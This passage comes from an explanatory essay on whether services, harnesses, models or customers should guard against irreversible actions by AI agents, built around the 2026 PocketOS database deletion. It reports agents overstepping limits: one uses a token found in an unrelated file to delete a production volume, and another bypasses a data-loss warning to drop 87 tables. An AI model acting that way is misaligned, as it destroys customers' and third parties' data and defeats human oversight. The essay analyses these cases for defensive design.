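# Who should own the safeguards against irreversible actions by AI agents, tool providers or agent builders

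## The steps between an agent's decision and its effect

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps with little human input. Businesses use agents to write and run code, manage cloud servers, send messages and pay invoices. Much of that work happens on systems that other companies operate, so an agent's mistake usually passes through software from several companies before it does damage. This happened in April 2026, when an agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS.

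People disagree about which of four parties should prevent such mistakes when they can't be undone. The *model developer* trains the model. The *agent builder* makes the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and can ask for approval or refuse. The *service*, or tool provider, means both the system that carries out the action and the company behind it. The *customer* runs the agent and gives it credentials. One company can fill two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and makes Claude Code, an agent for programming. The action may also harm a *third party*, someone who has no contract with the agent builder or the service.

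### One request, from task to effect

Suppose the office manager of a small firm asks an agent to cut the cloud bill by removing storage the firm no longer uses. One disk, labeled "archive-2", holds seven years of client records, and no program has read it for months.

The manager has the most control before the agent runs, when choosing which agent to use, which accounts to connect and how much access to give. Only the manager knows that "no longer uses" meant some old test copies, and what the client records are worth. But the manager may not know how the agent tends to fail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same gap for users in general, who best understand what they will do with an AI system but may never learn of limitations found earlier in the supply chain. Once the agent is running, the manager can stop it only if they are watching or if the harness pauses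 for approval.

The harness now passes the request to the model, along with whatever context is available. This can include standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier steps (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*). The model answers in text. To request an action, it gives the name of a tool, say "delete disk", and its arguments, here the identifier of archive-2, in a fixed format. Nothing has happened to the disk yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise says that the application executes the code.

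The model developer influences this moment mainly through training, which ended before the manager typed anything. The model works only from its context, which includes a tool's description and results but never the code behind the tool. If the description omits that the service keeps deleted disks for a week, the model has no reliable way to find out. It can still ask a question or decline to propose the deletion.

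The harness, which the agent builder wrote, then reads the model's reply and can run the command, refuse it, or show it to the manager and wait. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the agent software is responsible for acting on the model's reply because "it doesn't have to." The harness has the manager's instruction and the record of every earlier step, but its only information about the cloud account is what the tools have returned.

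Actions are also harder for the harness to identify when the tool is a general one. A builder can easily attach a rule to a tool called "delete disk", but if the model instead writes a shell command, a line of text that the computer executes directly, the harness has to recognise the deletion within that line. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls. The guide also points out that a harness can run on the customer's machine, on a platform provider's servers, or across both. Blaming the harness for failing to stop an action therefore means blaming different companies in different deployments.

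The command leaves the harness through an API, the interface through which programs, rather than people, send requests to a service. A *token* travels with it, a secret string that authorises the request. Many services use bearer tokens, and the name is literal. Under the standard that Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, wrote for them, anyone who holds the token can use it in any way that any other holder can. (For this reason Kasselman and colleagues want the harness to keep tokens away from the model altogether, since an attacker might talk the model into disclosing them.)

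A token has a *scope*, the set of actions it permits. There is no central registry of scopes. The server that issues the tokens defines them, so the customer can choose only from the scopes offered on the service's side. If the narrowest one available is "manage storage", the customer cannot give the agent a token that lets it list disks but not delete them.

The service acts last, starting by checking the token. Jones and Hardt specify that it should return one error if the token is expired or revoked, and another, "insufficient_scope", if the token is valid but does not cover the request. Engineers use the term *server-side enforcement* for a check that the service makes on every request, whatever software sent it. If the token passes, an ordinary service deletes the disk.

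The type of token determines whether the service can identify who sent a request. Kasselman and colleagues describe tokens that name both the agent and the person it acts for. They say a static API key, a long-lived string that a customer creates once and pastes into a program, does not "convey identity". With such a key, the cloud company can see that a deletion request came from the firm's account, but not whether the manager or the agent sent it. The company also cannot see what happened in the harness, and would have received exactly the same request if the manager had clicked "approve" there. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept such a click as authorisation on its own. They want the harness to turn it into a fresh grant from the server that issues the tokens, for instance through a prompt on the user's phone. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has since adopted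 their proposal and replaced it with its own draft, so the proposal indicates where standards may go rather than what services do today.

The service has information that the others lack. The cloud company can see how large archive-2 is, when a program last read it and whether a second copy exists. It can also see how often other customers delete a disk like this one and then write to support in a panic. But it cannot see the task. OpenAI's guide shows how much that matters with the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep the invoices flowing. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, so every component permits the payment, as would a payment service that checks vendor and amount. Yet the organisation never authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

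Until the service acts, any party that notices the error in time can stop it. After that, the disk can be restored only if someone kept a copy. If the firm has none, only the service could have one.

### What makes an action irreversible

An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost close to that of the harm itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws the line in a similar place, at actions for which no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. The word "compensation" matters here, because putting things back and making up for them are different remedies. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

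- someone recorded the earlier state in full;
- the person or program that acted can write that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The same command from an agent to delete a disk can be reversible or irreversible, depending on how the cloud company handles it. If the company erases archive-2 at once and the firm has no backup, the deletion is irreversible because no record of the earlier state exists. If the company only marks the disk as deleted and keeps it for a fixed period, a practice called *soft delete*, the deletion is reversible until the period ends. If only the company's support staff can restore the disk, the firm depends on their goodwill and speed.

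Deleting the stored copy of an email does not undo its effect once an outside recipient has read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, whatever happens to the message later. A follow-up can soften the effect, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as compensatable because a cancellation message can follow it. A follow-up can correct a wrong meeting time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential salary list. The email provider also affects whether the action can be reversed. If it holds each message for a minute before delivery, the sender can fully reverse the action during that minute.

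A bank transfer differs from both. Money is interchangeable, so a refund makes up nearly all of the sender's loss, which a second email cannot do. But the sender needs the recipient or a bank to cooperate to get the money back, and a fraudulent recipient will not. *Task-State Governance* lists completed financial settlements as irreversible, while OpenAI's guide says more cautiously that sending funds may be difficult to contain or reverse. The payment service can again delay the point at which the action becomes hard to reverse, by holding an unusual payment before it settles.

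Actions may be hard to sort into these classes ahead of time. *Revisable by Design* treats the reversible share of a task as a property of its tools that can be known before the task begins, but experiments by Waghmare and Sufi suggest that this is too simple. They let an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the agent's starting version, which wiped out the later work. An action can thus become harder to undo after it is taken, without anyone noticing. Classification also depends on judgment. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools in a draft registry and placed 115 of them in the most severe class. When one of the two then reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. The reviewer was not independent, so the figure does not measure anyone's accuracy. The disagreements are still informative because they included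 who can perform the recovery and whether an outsider might have been watching.

### Three meanings of "own"

Owning a safeguard can mean building it, taking the blame when it is missing, or paying for the loss, and one party may do any of these without the others. Suppose the cloud company offers no recovery period, which only it could have built. The firm's director blames the manager, who connected the agent, and the manager blames the agent. The firm bears most of the loss because its storage contract limits what the cloud company owes. The firm's clients, who have no contract with the cloud company or the agent builder, bear the rest.

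Much advice on agents assigns these roles to different parties without saying so. OpenAI's guide recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so that payment actions enforce thresholds and code repositories block unsafe changes. It also says that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome." These statements are consistent because the first is about building and the second about blame, though a company that sells agents has an interest in both. Burgess gives "ultimate responsibility" to both the agent software and its owner, and "final responsibility" to the end user, but each is responsible for something different. The software is responsible for protecting the user and cleaning up after harm to third parties, the owner for answering for the agent, and the end user for choosing to use the whole chain.

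Responsibility is clearest when a person is using the agent directly. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* holds an employee accountable for the result of using an agent on a laptop, as for anything else that happens under that employee's credentials. It considers accountability ambiguous once the agent uses those credentials in systems the employee is not watching. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) goes further and says that under current designs, responsibility in agent systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable.

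Separating the three roles has a drawback. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, which can undermine it when the responsible party lacks practical control. It also describes how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. That list has no separate category for a service that only receives and carries out an agent's request. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Singapore government's revised framework for agents distinguishes platform providers from system providers and app developers.

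### The four positions

The positions below can overlap, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) argues for defences at every level. The positions differ over who has the duty when the other parties have failed.

The service should enforce the safeguards. It receives every request, whatever software sent it, and carries out the action, so a check there still works even when the model, the harness and the customer have all made mistakes.

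The harness should enforce the safeguards because it has access to both the customer's instruction and the proposed action. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, Liu (2026) adds that the risks arise between the model's output and the outside world, where they are hard to manage with controls on the model alone.

**The model should be trained not to make mistakes.** If the model never proposes the deletion, no later step has to catch it, and the developer's training affects every agent built on the model. Anthropic, for example, places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming.

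**The customer should limit what the agent can reach.** The customer knows what the data is worth and decides which credentials to hand over, and an agent cannot delete a disk it cannot access. The original version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and its access to outside systems at the planning stage.

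## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database on a volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. A volume is a disk that keeps its data when programs restart. In April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor was the harness, Anthropic the model developer, Railway the service and PocketOS the customer.

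Nearly all public information about the agent's session comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post that PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote the day after the deletion.

### From a staging task to a missing database

On Friday, April 24, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which required a token. It searched the available files and found a token in one unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services.

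The agent sent Railway's API one request containing the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and a volume ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers depended on. The volume's backups disappeared from view with it. Crane says this took nine seconds but doesn't say when the count starts.

Within ten minutes, Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible." The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The customers had no contract with Railway or Cursor, and most had probably never heard of PocketOS.

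The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both report a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, however, PocketOS had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again on the old backup by then, so the length of the outage is unclear.

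Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 message in which Crane passed on the news from Railway's chief executive, and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, and PocketOS spent the weekend not knowing whether it would.

Another Railway customer had fared worse eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API operation and asked on Railway's support forum for any existing snapshot. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The employee didn't mention the offsite "disaster backups" that Railway, after the PocketOS incident, said it maintains even for customers who don't set up backups. The thread doesn't show whether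 anyone looked for such a backup.

### What each party could have done

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced a list of rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, many commenters objected that a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. They have a point about motives, but the explanation is still a clue to the agent's instructions, because it quotes two of them. One was never to guess, and the other was not to run destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked. Neither mentions cloud storage, though any sensible reader would apply them to it.

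According to the same explanation, the agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging and never checked whether other environments used the volume. It could have checked with a query, documented in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, that returns a volume's details in a specific environment. It could also have asked before deleting the volume. PocketOS had paid for the most expensive model and given it explicit rules. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing," and the incident supports that conclusion.

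Cursor's software had the whole command before it ran, including the address, the token and the word "volumeDelete". A simple text search would have found this deletion, though others can be hard to spot in shell commands. The software couldn't have determined from the ID that the volume was in production, but it could have paused before any deletion on a remote server, or run the agent in a sandbox without access to the token. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" for such commands.

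How badly Cursor failed depends on details that remain unclear. Crane doesn't say in the post whether PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval. One Hacker News commenter quotes a separate message from Crane's X account stating that the agent was in "plan mode", which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves. If so, Cursor broke a specific promise. Another commenter thought Crane was exaggerating, while several said they had seen coding agents edit files in modes that should have prevented it. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the product enforced plan mode.

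Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about the deletion from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered, and neither company appears to have published one since. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

### The token and its scope

Crane and Railway disagree most directly about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which lists several levels of access. An account token reaches everything the user can reach, a workspace token reaches one team's workspace, and a project token reaches one project or a single environment within it. Third-party apps can also request specific permissions from the user through OAuth. The PocketOS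 token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" led to too much access.

Narrower tokens existed, as an August 2025 version of Railway's *Public API Reference* already distinguished tokens for one team from tokens for a whole account. But these levels limit where a token works, and Crane needed to limit what the token could do there. Railway's *Public API*, the current documentation, lists no token that can only manage domains. A project token for the production environment might well have been able to delete the production volume too.

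A token limited to staging might have prevented the loss. However, in Railway's API one volume can have instances in several environments, and the agent asked to delete the volume itself. A Hacker News commenter inferred that PocketOS was sharing one volume between staging and production. If so, a staging token might have been enough to delete it. Neither Crane nor Railway has settled whether the volume was shared. Some Railway tokens did have limited access, contrary to Crane's claim, but Crane was right that none fitted the job.

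PocketOS also made mistakes that Crane's post leaves out. Without checking what a powerful token could do, it left the token where the agent could read it. It also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Commenters harshly criticized both mistakes.

### Railway's API and backups

Abdelwahab explains that the server treated the request like one from a deployment script. Railway could not have seen that the agent's task concerned staging, but it already had a safeguard that works without that knowledge. In August 2025, Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced that deleted volumes would stay recoverable for 48 hours. The announcement made no exception for the API, but the 48 hours applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, while deletions through the API remained immediate.

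Railway knew about the gap. Its employee had told antjanlaban on the forum that the API "bypasses this safeguard", and the API documentation warned that deletion was permanent. Abdelwahab says the agent used a "legacy endpoint", but that is hard to reconcile with the 2025 documentation, which describes the public API as the one the dashboard uses.

The backups failed for a related reason. Crane had relied on Railway's volume backups, and afterwards found a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Crane argues that a copy that disappears with the original is only a snapshot. Abdelwahab says that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. PocketOS couldn't see the backups that Saturday, so it couldn't use them. A recent copy stored with another company,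 out of the token's reach, would have let it restore the database without waiting for Railway.

### What Railway changed

Despite their angry exchange, Crane and Railway agree on some remedies. Crane demanded confirmations that an agent can't complete alone, tokens limited to specific operations, backups stored separately from the original data, published recovery commitments, and enforcement outside the model's instructions. Abdelwahab wrote that destructive actions should come with a way to undo them and that token scopes should match the task.

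Within days, Railway added a way to undo these deletions. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that volumes deleted through the API stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they do when deleted in the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

The delay does not prevent every loss of data. Later in May, a customer reported losing production data after replacing a volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). According to the reply on Railway's forum, the delay covers deleting a volume but not wiping its contents. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A newer guide, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, advises customers to export their own copies, because only offsite exports survive the deletion of a volume or project.

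The delay can also confuse callers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon described deleting a volume in August and getting a success message, but the volume was still listed. The customer kept repeating the deletion until Railway's support bot explained the 48-hour wait. An agent could easily repeat the request in the same way.

Railway has changed its tokens less. It now advises developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job, but when dimau asked for a read-only token in August, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, the accepted answer was that none existed. The suggested alternative was Railway's MCP server, along with written instructions telling the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive. PocketOS had also relied on written instructions.

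A week before the PocketOS deletion, Railway released a remote server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Users can log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, which avoids leaving a long-lived token in a file. Abdelwahab claims that because the server offers only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

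That claim is too strong. In May the server had a short list of tools, but the current documentation lists tools that delete backups and uninstall database extensions. Railway labels destructive tools, and "clients that respect these hints" ask the user for confirmation, so this protection depends on the harness. Anthropic's directory entry for the Railway connector says there will be explicit confirmation but doesn't mention that condition. Railway advises customers to keep the server away from critical environments where possible.

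The MCP server also does not stop an agent with shell access from finding a token and calling the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did. Railway's command-line tool has a command for running any operation in the public API, although Abdelwahab wanted agents to use interfaces designed for them. It refuses to delete individual files in a volume when an agent runs it, but it has a flag that lets callers skip the confirmation for deleting the whole volume.

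### Where would you type "DELETE"?

Crane complained that Railway's API never asked anyone to type "DELETE" to confirm. The Hacker News user ad_hockey asked where anyone would type it in an API. Often nobody is at a keyboard when the request is sent, so the software making the call would have to ask for confirmation first. The user whartung added that confirmation wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have said yes if asked whether it was sure, and would have made both calls if deletion had required two. On this view, the fix is to limit permissions, because an agent can't take an action that its token doesn't allow.

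There is some evidence that agents push through warnings. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a case in which an agent asked to add one field dropped 87 tables. Prisma's tool had blocked the command with a warning about data loss, but the error text included the option to bypass the warning, and the agent used it. One commenter in a longer copy of the thread informally compared models and found Claude more likely to work around a failed deletion and GPT more likely to stop and ask. The commenter didn't think asking made users much safer, because people who see many prompts start approving them without reading.

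Other programmers answered that APIs can do more than ask "are you sure?" The user falcor84 had built APIs that respond to a dangerous request by listing everything it would delete and issuing a one-time code. The caller must send back the code to proceed, and the code works only for that exact change. Others pointed to deletion protection at Amazon Web Services, a setting that someone must switch off in a separate request, and to Google's cloud database service, which can keep backups for some days after a database is deleted. The user dabinat favoured delaying every deletion by a few hours, since people delete the wrong thing however many prompts they see.

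Whartung's objection defeats a bare confirmation question. It also defeats deletion protection if the same token can switch the protection off, and one commenter wanted an agent to do exactly that when told to delete a server. The objection is weaker against a dry run, which gives the agent new information. If the agent's explanation is accurate, it wrongly thought that the volume mattered only to staging. A list showing the production database and its backups would have contradicted that, though nobody knows whether the model would then have stopped.

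Crane also suggests in the post that approval happen outside the API, by text message or email, so that the agent couldn't give it without access to the person's phone or inbox. In the thread, Crane went further and said that all destructive actions should require human intervention. The user Someone1234 replied that this would defeat the purpose of having such operations in an API, because nobody could automate deleting anything.

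The permissions argument fits the PocketOS case well, because a token that could manage only domains would have stopped the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning. But PocketOS couldn't choose a scope that Railway didn't offer, so much of the responsibility under this argument falls on Railway, even though many commenters used it to blame PocketOS. Narrower permissions also wouldn't help someone like antjanlaban, who meant to delete a volume and had permission to do so, but picked the wrong one.

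A delay would have covered both cases, because it works regardless of who sends the request or why. Railway had already built one for its dashboard. A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. The database would probably still have gone offline on Friday afternoon, but PocketOS could have restored it before the rental counters opened on Saturday.

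## The security rule that a server should never trust its client

The case for making a service like Railway responsible rests largely on a security rule, much older than AI agents, that a server should never trust its client. The client is the program that sends requests, and the server is the system that carries them out. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent and its harness were the client, and Railway's API was the server.

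### A price the buyer can change

Suppose a buyer adds a jacket to an online shop's cart, and the browser sends the shop a request with the item and its price. The buyer controls the browser, so they can change the price before it sends the request. If the shop charges whatever price it receives, the buyer can get the jacket for a few cents. In PortSwigger's *Lab*, a web security exercise, students buy a leather jacket this way from an imitation shop. A safe shop ignores the price in the request and charges the price in its own records.

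Real software has had this flaw for decades. *Example*, a Columbia University lecture slide, cites a February 2000 security alert about at least 11 shopping-cart programs that accepted altered prices. A September 2026 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a WordPress plugin that let people complete a paid registration without paying because it never checked the total on the server.

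*CWE-602*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the organisation MITRE, describes a server that relies on the client for "a mechanism that is intended to protect the server." In one of its examples, a program has one command for logging in and another for changing an address. The client sends the second only after the first succeeds, so the server doesn't check again that the user has logged in. An attacker can remove the login step from the client and change someone else's address. MITRE's remedy is to repeat every client-side security check on the server. It still sees some use for the client's checks, because they give honest users quick feedback and can help reveal attacks. If a request that the client should have blocked reaches the server, it is suspicious.

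The principle behind this advice dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight rules for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, *complete mediation*, states that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the person's permissions may have changed. They also pointed out that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

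Koster, a game designer, put the rule more bluntly in *The Laws of Online World Design*: "The client is in the hands of the enemy." Koster says others used the phrase first. Players own the computers that the game runs on, and some players rewrite the program. Koster's *How to hack an MMO* describes players who walk through walls by ignoring the server's corrections. If the player's computer enforces the waiting time between attacks, the player can remove it.

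The designers of Habitat, an early online world for the Commodore 64 home computer, tried to follow the rule from the start. According to *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, they made exceptions for a few features where they thought cheating wouldn't matter much. Players then altered their software to cheat in those features.

Designers keep making such exceptions because checking everything on the server uses more bandwidth and slows the game down. One reader of Koster's post suggested saving resources by checking recordings for cheating afterwards and undoing its effects, but this works only if the effects can be undone.

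### The same argument for agents

Applied to agents, the argument has four steps:

1. A service cannot tell which harness sent a request, or whether a harness sent it at all. It accepts any correctly written request with a valid token.
2. A model with access to a shell can write such a request itself. The request then skips the harness's own tool for that action, along with any rule attached to the tool.
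3. A check in that tool therefore covers only some of the requests that reach the service, and the service doesn't know which ones.
4. A rule that must hold for every request has to be checked where the action happens.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a security guide for applications built on language models, also tells developers to authorise actions in the systems that carry them out, rather than let the model decide what is allowed. It cites the principle of complete mediation.

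The PocketOS deletion illustrates the first two steps. The agent called Railway's API directly, and Abdelwahab writes that it "got the same answer a CI job would have." A CI job is a script that tests or releases code automatically, usually with nobody watching.

A service couldn't reliably verify a harness on a customer's laptop, because the customer controls the laptop. Koster describes the same problem with Warden, a program from the game company Blizzard that runs alongside the game and scans the player's computer for cheating tools. A skilled player can alter Warden or filter its reports because it runs on the player's own computer. Tokens that name the agent would help the service tell agents from people, but they wouldn't prove that the harness had asked anyone for approval.

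An agent builder can make the harness's check cover every request an agent sends by running the agent in a sandbox with no network access except through approved tools. The service's provider still couldn't rely on that check, because the service receives requests from many customers and the provider can't see which of them use a sandbox.

The fourth step also allows the check to sit outside the service. In a post for the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), Angie Jones suggests enforcing authorisation "at the server or gateway." A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and the service. If the customer runs a gateway that holds the only token, the agent cannot act without passing the gateway's checks, and complete mediation is satisfied without any change to the service. But the customer then has to keep every other token out of the agent's reach, which PocketOS failed to do when it left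 a powerful one in a file. A check in the service works even when a customer makes that mistake.

### Protecting customers from their own agents

In the shop and the games, the cheater harms someone else. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* contrasts this with altering a single-player game, which it compares to cheating at solitaire because only the cheater bears the consequences. An agent that deletes its own customer's database looks more like the solitaire case, because the service loses nothing and its other customers' data is safe. Read strictly, CWE-602 doesn't apply here, because a confirmation prompt in the harness protects the customer rather than the server.

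Saltzer and Schroeder also defined protection to exclude features that can only prevent mistakes. Many computers of the time had such features but no real security. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the features might prevent enough accidents that any breach would probably be deliberate. A harness that asks for confirmation before deleting a disk is one such feature. It would be a poor defence against a thief, but it could still stop many accidents.

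Checking the caller's authority more carefully wouldn't prevent these accidents, because the caller has the authority. In an example from Jones's AAIF post, a customer wants a new shipping address for account 123, but a typo in a support ticket leads the agent to change account 132 instead. The agent is allowed to update accounts, so complete mediation works as intended and the API reports success.

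The comparison with solitaire is too generous to agents, though. The people who came to collect their rental cars had not chosen to use PocketOS's agent, and they bore part of the loss. Agents also don't always stop at a warning, as a careless person might. In the case Prisma described, the agent read how to bypass the warning and did so. It wasn't trying to cheat anyone, but to a programmer designing a check, it would have looked much like a player trying to get around the rules. An attacker can also hide instructions in text that an agent reads, in which case an enemy really does control the client.

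Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles deal with accidents. *Least privilege* gives each program and user only the permissions the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from "an accident or error." *Separation of privilege* requires two keys, which different people or programs can hold, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat the protection. An agent could hold the key needed to request a deletion, while a person holds the key needed to complete it.

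Least privilege and separation of privilege are stronger grounds than complete mediation for placing a duty on services, because they still help when an authorised caller makes a mistake. They also usually depend on the service, since it defines the available scopes and a second key adds no protection if the service accepts a single key.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that resembles the PocketOS deletion more closely than any altered game does. It happened about eleven years before the paper was published, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record statistics there.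 The same directory contained the company's billing records.

One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy clears the code that wrote the output of blame, because it was correct when it was written and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and the company's for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

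The PocketOS agent was in a similar position. Its task was to fix a problem in staging, and its power to delete came from a token that Crane had created for managing web domains. Railway's server could check that the token permitted deletion, but the request didn't include the token's intended purpose. The comparison is imperfect because no outsider gave the agent a misleading name. Both the task and the token came from PocketOS, and the agent itself combined them. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates."

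Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and programs also needed permission for things other than files. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that each identify an object and permit a particular use of it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give. The compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics and can't mix up the two.

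Jones proposes the same remedy for the shipping address. The software running the agent would issue a capability that permits one update to account 123 and then expires, so an attempt to change account 132 would fail. This works only if the account number comes from what the customer approved. If the software takes it from the ticket with the typo, the capability will permit the wrong update.

Capabilities therefore don't help people who are mistaken about what they want changed. The Railway customer who picked the wrong one of two volumes would have issued a capability for that volume.

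### An outside client or a trusted insider?

How much a service owes its customers depends partly on whether it should trust the agents that call it. In *AI Agents Security*, Ayende advises companies to treat an agent as an untrusted outsider, even if they built it themselves. The agent gets the same access as the user it represents and must act through the company's API under the usual rules. If a customer under 18 has an agent add alcohol to the cart, the shop's own check should reject it, whatever the model decides.

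Ayende concludes that the agent can't cause any damage that the user couldn't also cause. A reader objected that it can cause damage the user never *would* cause, such as raising an automatic monthly contribution tenfold. The reply distinguished risks to the user from risks to the system, using the example of a grandmother who buys gift cards for a caller posing as her grandson, which is a problem but "not a problem for the bank."

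This model makes a service responsible for protecting itself and its other customers. It requires very little protection for a customer whose own agent makes a mistake, and that customer often bears most of the loss when a deletion can't be undone.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares models to employees instead. He argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026) that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised," even if it isn't malicious. Companies already know how to manage powerful insiders by establishing who each one is, limiting what each can do, keeping logs and setting boundaries. Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, and says that a model provider's assurances don't relieve the company using the model of responsibility. Neely (2026) adds in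 *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that companies don't give even a brilliant analyst signing rights on the treasury account.

The insider model treats the customer as the agent's employer, responsible for setting its limits. That position suits Microsoft, which sells both cloud services and AI agents. But a customer can only manage an agent like an employee if the services it uses accept a separate identity for the agent, offer narrow permissions and record which requests the agent made.

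Nadella also wants an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task. This could help when an agent is working through a long list of deletions. It would not help with a single request that erases a database, unless something delays the deletion long enough for a person to react.

An agent can fit both models at once. PocketOS's agent was an insider at PocketOS and an outside client at Railway. PocketOS had not limited the agent as an employer should. Railway saw a valid token, so it had no reason under the classic rule to refuse the request.

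Under the rule, a service can't rely on a check in the agent's harness for anything it must guarantee. The rule doesn't determine which guarantees the service should make. Railway's server followed the rule by checking the token before the deletion, but the token allowed its holder to delete any volume immediately. The case for narrower tokens or a recovery period has to rest on other grounds, such as the cost of providing them and the losses they would prevent.

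Saltzer and Schroeder also give a reason not to put every safeguard in the service. Under their principle of *least common mechanism*, designers should minimize the machinery that all users depend on, because it has to satisfy every one of them. Where possible, they prefer functions that individual users can replace or decline. A service that required human approval for every deletion would not suit customers whose scripts remove temporary disks all day. A recovery period would suit more of them, since the scripts could keep running, although customers who need their data erased immediately would still object.

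## Safeguards a service can build into its own interface

Besides carrying out or refusing a valid request, a service can delay it, keep a copy of the affected data, require a second permission, or first list what the request would destroy. With agents, it matters a great deal whether the caller can bypass the safeguard alone. Some safeguards hold whatever the caller does next, but a caller can bypass others by sending one more request or adding one word to the command, and the case of the 87 dropped tables suggests that an agent may well do so.

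### Narrow permissions

With a token that could only list disks, the office manager's agent couldn't have deleted archive-2, however sound its reasons looked.

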